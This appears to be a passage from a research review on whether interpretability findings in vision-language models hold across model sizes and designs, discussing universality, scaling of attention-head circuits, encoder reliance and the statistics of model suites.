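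Olah and colleagues' main example is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved lines at a particular angle. They found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. They gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves in one network, InceptionV1. For example, when they rotated an image, one detector gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next angle started. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand and got similar behaviour.

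Later work on much smaller networks partly supports the claim. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) examines networks that learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group. One of these tasks is addition modulo 113, where the network reads a and b and outputs the remainder of a + b after division by 113. The network can solve it with rotations. It picks a whole number k, called a frequency, and represents a as a rotation through the angle 2πka/113. Rotating by the angle for a and then by the angle for b gives the angle for a + b. Each candidate answer c then gets a score proportional to

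cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This is largest, at 1, when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answers score 0.998, so the network adds up several frequencies to separate the right answer from the wrong ones.

The networks differ in which frequencies they use, even when only the random seed changes.

| Seed | Frequencies learned | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 | 1.88 × 10⁻⁷ |
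| 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 | 3.89 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 | 3.39 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 | 1.53 × 10⁻⁷ |

All four networks solve the task almost perfectly, and the frequencies listed explain 95 to 98% of the variation in their output scores. But only frequency 56 appears in more than one network. The networks use the same algorithm with mostly different frequencies, so a claim of universality has to specify whether it is about the algorithm or its components.

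*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* looks directly for shared components in pairs of large vision models. A few hundred shared features per pair are enough to keep 89 to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. This is good evidence that the models in each pair overlap, although each model may also have other features that would do the same job.

### Rankings and mechanisms can change separately

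A ranking compares the scores of two designs, while a mechanism is a way of computing something inside one model. Two models can have similar internals and very different scores. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found this at a single size in *LatentLens*, where they trained nine VLMs by pairing three backbones of 7B to 8B parameters with three vision encoders and updating only the connector.

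Their method finds the words that visual tokens most resemble. They ran each backbone on nearly 3 million captions and stored the vectors it produced for the words. For a visual token from a given layer, they then found the five most similar stored vectors and had GPT-5 judge whether any of the five words fitted that part of the image. For example, the token for a patch showing a clock tower might be closest to the vector for "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower.

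The models with CLIP or SigLIP encoders average 6.8 out of 10 for caption quality, and those with DINOv2 average 4.4. Yet in almost all of the nine models, including those with DINOv2, between 60 and 85% of visual tokens resemble a fitting word at every layer, so this internal measure would not have predicted which models write better captions.

When the backbone grows, a ranking can hold or reverse, and a mechanism can persist or change, which gives four combinations. In the simplest, both stay the same. In MM1.5, dynamic image splitting beat static splitting on text-heavy images from 1B to 30B. If the models find and read the relevant text in the same way at every size, the extra detail helps them all for the same reason. MM1.5 did not examine the models' internals, so only the stable ranking is known.

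A mechanism can also change with scale while the ranking of designs stays the same. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL a simple task that both solve almost perfectly. When they blocked one small group of attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens), the 8B model kept 8% of its answers and the 32B model kept all of them. If a rival design had scored 5 points lower at both sizes, the ranking would have stayed the same, and the scores would not have shown the change in mechanism.

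Conversely, a design conclusion can reverse without a change of mechanism. One possible example is Marafioti and colleagues' finding that very small models do better when visual tokens are compressed more heavily than is usual in larger models. Small and large models could still find the relevant tokens in the same way, even if small backbones handle long sequences less well.

The training-order reversal in Qwen2.5-VL is probably an example of both changing, because the same connector training erases learned refusals at 7B but not at 32B or 72B. Nobody has identified the components responsible.

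Each of these examples supplies only part of the evidence. No published study appears to compare two designs at two sizes while measuring both their scores and the same mechanism in each.

### Three ways to interpret a reversal

One interpretation is that a reversal undermines the suite as evidence for universal mechanisms. A model's score depends on what it computes, so if design A wins at 7B and loses at 70B, some cause of performance must act differently at the two sizes. A suite of 7B models shows only how that cause acts at 7B. In the training-order case, a researcher with only the 7B results could reasonably have concluded that training the connector last overwrites refusals in VLMs generally, but this does not hold for the larger models.

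The argument works there because the claim about the mechanism predicts the score that changed. Many claims about mechanisms make no such prediction. For instance, a finding that VLMs locate an object before naming it doesn't imply that SigLIP will beat CLIP, so a reversal between those two encoders would be weak evidence against that finding.

Another interpretation is that the suite's findings survive, because the same mechanism can be worth more at one size than at another. Suppose that design A uses more visual tokens than design B. The extra detail is worth 3 points at every size, but the longer sequence costs 42/N points, where N is the backbone size in billions of parameters. A's lead is then

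Δ(N) = 3 − 42/N

In the invented example, A trails by 3 points at 7B, ties at 14B and leads by 2.4 points at 70B. This reversal could happen even if all the models read the image with the same mechanism. A poorly chosen learning rate could also change the ranking, as the dispute over encoder-free models showed. A reversal is therefore little reason to doubt what the suite found at 7B. But the 7B results are not evidence about 70B models, whose mechanism might have changed as well.

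A reversal can also be useful, because it gives researchers a specific difference to explain. They can take both designs at both sizes and measure how much each model depends on the mechanism, for example by blocking some attention heads and counting the answers it loses. Call this reliance m. The quantity to look at is

D = [m(A, large) − m(A, small)] − [m(B, large) − m(B, small)]

Suppose that both designs lose 60% of their answers at 7B when the heads are blocked, but at 70B design A loses 10% and design B loses 60%. Then D is −50 percentage points, and A's change of mechanism is a good candidate for the cause of the reversal. If the loss had fallen to 10% for both designs, D would be zero. The mechanism would have changed equally in both, so that change would be a poor explanation for the reversal.

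A large model has thousands of attention heads, and some will differ between designs by chance. Researchers would therefore need to pick the heads using one set of questions and test them on another. They would also need to show that intervening on those heads changes the gap between the designs.

The three interpretations conflict less than they seem to. A reversal is direct evidence against a claim that predicted the small-scale ranking, but it doesn't affect most other claims. In either case, researchers can use it to decide which models to examine. A stable ranking is little evidence that the mechanism stayed the same, since the mechanism can change without changing the ranking. How much researchers can learn about the effect of size from a suite of models depends mainly on which sizes it includes.

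### Why twenty variants can amount to one observation

Suppose a team trains twenty VLMs with different encoders, connectors and training schedules, and finds the same mechanism in all of them. If the twenty were independent draws from VLMs in general, the team could say with 95% confidence that at most about 14% of VLMs lack the mechanism. With only two independent models, that limit would be 78%.

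Twenty variants that share one backbone family, one dataset and one size are far from independent. If the mechanism depends on any of these, it will be present in all of them or absent from all of them. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent models that n similar ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variation among all VLMs that comes from factors the variants have in common.

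| ρ | 20 variants are worth | 100 variants are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Unless ρ is close to zero, training eighty more variants adds almost no information. The team can't estimate ρ from its own suite, because the factors its variants share don't vary within it. On the question of model size, the twenty variants are close to a single observation, however many design choices they cover.

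The LatentLens suite has an important advantage over this invented one because its nine models use backbones from three families, so a result that holds in all nine is unlikely to be peculiar to one family. But all nine are 7B to 8B models trained on the same captions, so on their own they show little about the effect of size or data.

Varying one factor at a time is not always enough to establish a general rule, because the factor's effect can depend on what is held fixed. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) measured how well a linear map can predict a language model's representations from a vision model's, and vice versa. Across many pairs of models, the match was best in the middle and late layers. However, the effect of more training data depended on the training method. The match improved from DINO to DINOv2, which was trained on far more data,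 but worsened when AugReg, another method, used a larger dataset. A suite of models built on either method alone would have suggested a general rule about data that the other contradicts. He and colleagues say that their experiment cannot cleanly separate the effects of data and training method.

Four training runs of the same modular addition network, with different random seeds, learned four different sets of frequencies. If a suite trains each design only once, a difference between two variants may therefore come from the seed rather than the encoder.

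### What happens to mechanisms as models grow

Researchers first tested this on text models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) applied standard interpretability methods to Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70B model. It found attention heads that pick out the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions, but its explanation of what the heads compute held only partly when the researchers changed the answer labels. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) compared models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on several simple tasks. The same algorithms recurred across sizes, but larger models tended to have larger circuits.

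The closest equivalent for VLMs is the study by Gandikota and colleagues, who repeated one causal analysis on Qwen3-VL models of 2B, 4B, 8B and 32B. The model sees a strip of panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside, and answers questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" At 8B, three groups of heads do most of the work:

- **Binding heads** match the word "star" with the panel that contains a star, which produces a pointer to that panel.
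- **Relay heads** carry the pointer to the place in the text where the answer begins.
- **Gaze heads** follow the pointer back to the image and fetch the letter.

To test this account, the team ran the model on two different strips and copied selected activations from the first run into the second. They chose the strips so that each kind of information would lead to a different letter. If the copied activation contains a pointer to the third panel, the model should answer with the letter in the third panel of the second strip. If it contains the answer itself, the model should repeat the letter from the first strip.

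They searched for the heads afresh at each size and got these results:

| Test | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer moves when they copy the binding heads' output | 86.0% | 93.5% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| Pointer moves when they copy what the relay heads read | 84.5% | 95.5% | 89.0% | 84.0% |
| Answers kept with binding heads blocked from the image | 12.0% | 57.5% | 84.9% | 100.0% |
| Answers kept with relay heads blocked from the text | 3.0% | 28.0% | 7.8% | 100.0% |
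| Answers kept with gaze heads blocked from the image | 25.5% | 95.5% | 88.2% | 100.0% |

The first two rows barely change with size, so each model has heads that are *sufficient* to move the pointer. The last three rows show whether those heads are *necessary*, and they change a lot with size. The 2B model loses most of its answers when any one of the three groups is removed. The 32B model loses none, so it must have other ways of reaching the answer.

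Some of this change may come from the relative size of the intervention. Blocking 16 relay heads removes 1.4% of the heads in the 8B model but 0.4% of those in the 32B model. Blocking 1.4% of the heads in the 32B model, or about 57, might have damaged it too.

Another experiment shows how testing a fixed number of heads can make the same mechanism look like a different one at larger scale. When several panels contain a star, the model lists their letters in order and has to keep track of how far it has got. At 8B, the team could change the model's recorded position in 84.2% of cases by altering what the 16 binding heads read. At 32B, the same method worked in only 23.0% of cases. A new search of the 32B model found 64 heads that gave 68.0%, as much as altering all 4,096. Without the binding heads, the rest of that group had no effect. The mechanism had spread over more heads, and the original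 test covered too few of them.

The individual gaze heads don't carry over between model sizes. When the team used an existing list of the 8B model's gaze heads to pick heads at the same positions in the smaller models, the answer moved in 56.0% of cases at 4B and 10.0% at 2B. As with the modular addition networks, the algorithm recurs without exactly the same components.

These are released models, and the visual side of Qwen3-VL also changes between the 4B and 8B versions, so backbone size may not explain every difference. The Prismatic checkpoints would avoid some of this problem because they include models that differ only in backbone size (7B or 13B). Nobody appears to have published an interpretability analysis of them at both sizes.

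In their controlled suite, Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens entering the backbone most resembled text vectors from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, rather than those from the first layer. They called this the Mid-Layer Leap. They later tested larger models and found it again in all six released VLMs they examined, which range from 7B to 72B.

The share of visual tokens that resemble a fitting word is less stable. It averages 86% in Molmo-7B-D and 78% in Molmo-72B, a modest drop within one family. It is 55 to 62% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B but only 33 to 35% in LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Those larger models belong to later generations with different training, so the steeper drop can't be attributed to size alone. Testing only 7B models would have led to the right conclusion about the Mid-Layer Leap but overestimated how readable the tokens are in some larger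 models.

### Which encoder a model relies on

Some VLMs combine several vision encoders, which makes it possible to ask whether models of different sizes rely on the same one. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, did this for Cambrian-1, which has four. They replaced one encoder's output with zeros and measured the relative loss of accuracy:

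reliance = (full accuracy − accuracy without the encoder) / full accuracy

A negative value means that the model does better without the encoder. The figures below, in percent, follow from the published scores.

| Encoder removed | Text and charts, 3B | 8B | 13B | Vision-centric, 3B | 8B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 70.0 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 12.7 |
| CLIP | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
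| SigLIP | 3.7 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.6 | −16.2 | 1.5 |
| DINOv2 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 6.2 | −1.4 | 3.8 |

For reading text and charts, all three models depend overwhelmingly on ConvNeXt. On vision-centric tasks, such as judging spatial relations, removing SigLIP raises the 8B model's accuracy from 56.7 to 65.8 but makes the 3B and 13B models slightly worse. The full 8B model scores about 8 points below the 3B model on these tasks, and removing SigLIP brings it up to the level of the other two. This pattern looks more like a fault in the 8B model than an effect of size. Someone who compared only the 8B and 13B models could easily have mistaken it for a change of mechanism with scale.

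Wang and colleagues conclude that redundancy among the encoders increases as the language model grows. They cite the gap between the most and least useful encoder, which rises from 22.4% at 3B to 26.2% at 8B and 27.8% at 13B. Three models are weak evidence of a trend, and on vision-centric tasks the gap rises from 8.5% to 21.8%, then falls to 12.3%. The models may also differ in more than size.

Replacing missing features with zeros may exaggerate Cambrian-1's reliance on ConvNeXt. The team checked this method on another VLM, Eagle-X4 8B Plus, by removing three of its four encoders. Accuracy on TextVQA fell from 66.3 to 10.7 when they replaced the missing features with zeros, but only to 66.0 when they used the features' average value. A block of zeros is unlike any input the backbone has received before, and it seems to disrupt the model far more than losing the information does. The team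 did not report the same check for Cambrian-1, so its apparent dependence on ConvNeXt could also be much smaller with average values.

Interpretability tools can also work less well on larger models. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) scores explanations of CLIP-style encoders by whether the explanations point to the right object in an image. For SigLIP 2, scores fall from 0.89–0.90 with the smallest encoder to 0.80–0.85 with the largest. The smallest encoder also uses larger patches, which may make it easier to explain, and the original SigLIP shows no such drop between its two sizes. Still, if a mechanism seems to fade as models grow, researchers should check whether the tool has become less accurate.

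### A pattern that holds from small models to 72B

Some regularities hold across a wide range of model sizes. In *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared 58 models, most of them trained only on text, only on images or only on 3D point clouds. The vision models range from 5.7 million to 7 billion parameters, and the language models from 560 million to 72 billion.

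The comparison used 1,024 images with captions. For each one, the team found the ten most similar items according to one model, then looked up the neighbours of those ten according to the other model and checked whether the original item was among them. For pairs of vision and language models, it was among them 57.7% of the time when the first step used the language model and 56.6% when it used the vision model. The team interprets this asymmetry as a sign that vision models' representations move towards the structure of language.

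On average, the difference has the same sign for all 22 vision models and for 28 of the 29 language models. This makes it a good example of a pattern that doesn't depend on size, although the difference is only about 1 percentage point. Zhang, Shao and colleagues showed with synthetic data that the asymmetry can arise simply because one model's representations are more tightly packed, so convergence towards language is only one possible explanation. The result also comes from separate vision and language models, so it doesn't show that a mechanism inside VLMs persists across sizes.

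Comparing dense VLMs of different sizes can't show whether the mechanisms found in them also occur in mixture-of-experts models when different experts process the image and the question. A dense model has no router, so it can't contain experts that specialise in images or text, whatever its size. The VLMs in Gandikota and colleagues' comparison across sizes are all dense.

### Claims that a suite can support

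A suite supports calling a mechanism *universal within the tested range* if the mechanism recurs in every model that can do the task. The stated range should include model sizes as well as designs. Gandikota and colleagues ran some of their tests on five VLMs from other families. They looked for a "cursor", their term for an internal record of the last panel in the list that the model has dealt with. Three of the five could do the list task, and all three had the cursor, as did Qwen3-VL-8B.

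| Model | Cases in which the copied cursor sets the next answer |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% |
| InternVL3-8B | 94% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86% |
| Pixtral-12B | 89% |

The other two, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Idefics3-8B, got at most 18.5% of the lists right. Their results aren't evidence for or against the cursor, because a model that fails the task may not need one. The evidence supports the claim that the cursor recurs across four model families at 8B to 12B parameters.

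A claim is *conditional on size* if the same test gives clearly different results at different model sizes. In the Qwen3-VL family, copying the cursor sets the next answer in at most 22% of cases at 2B and 53% at 4B, but in 98% at 8B and 100% at 32B. Someone who tested only the four models in the table could reasonably have concluded that the cursor is universal, which would be wrong for small models. The 2B model is also poor at the task, giving the right second letter for both strips in only 48% of pairs. It may lack a clean cursor because it is small or because it hasn't learned to make lists well, and training it further on lists would help to distinguish these explanations.

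The way these models choose their output language also depends on size. In the 8B model, replacing the output of 16 heads with output from another run made the model name the same object in another language in 95% of cases. The figure was 93% for the 4B model but only 24% for the 2B model, which instead copied the word from the other run in 56% of cases because it doesn't represent the object and the language separately.

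Researchers can say that a mechanism is untested outside the range they studied without weakening their findings. *Where To Look?* (2026) traces which image tokens affect a VLM's answer and finds that they overlap only weakly with the relevant part of the image. The paper leaves open whether this is a general property of VLMs or depends on the vision encoder. The planned follow-up repeats the analysis with SigLIP and with models of different generations. Claims based on a 7B suite need the same caution about size. If a mechanism appears in all twenty of the suite's variants, it recurs across those encoders, connectors and training methods at 7B, but its presence at 70B is untested.
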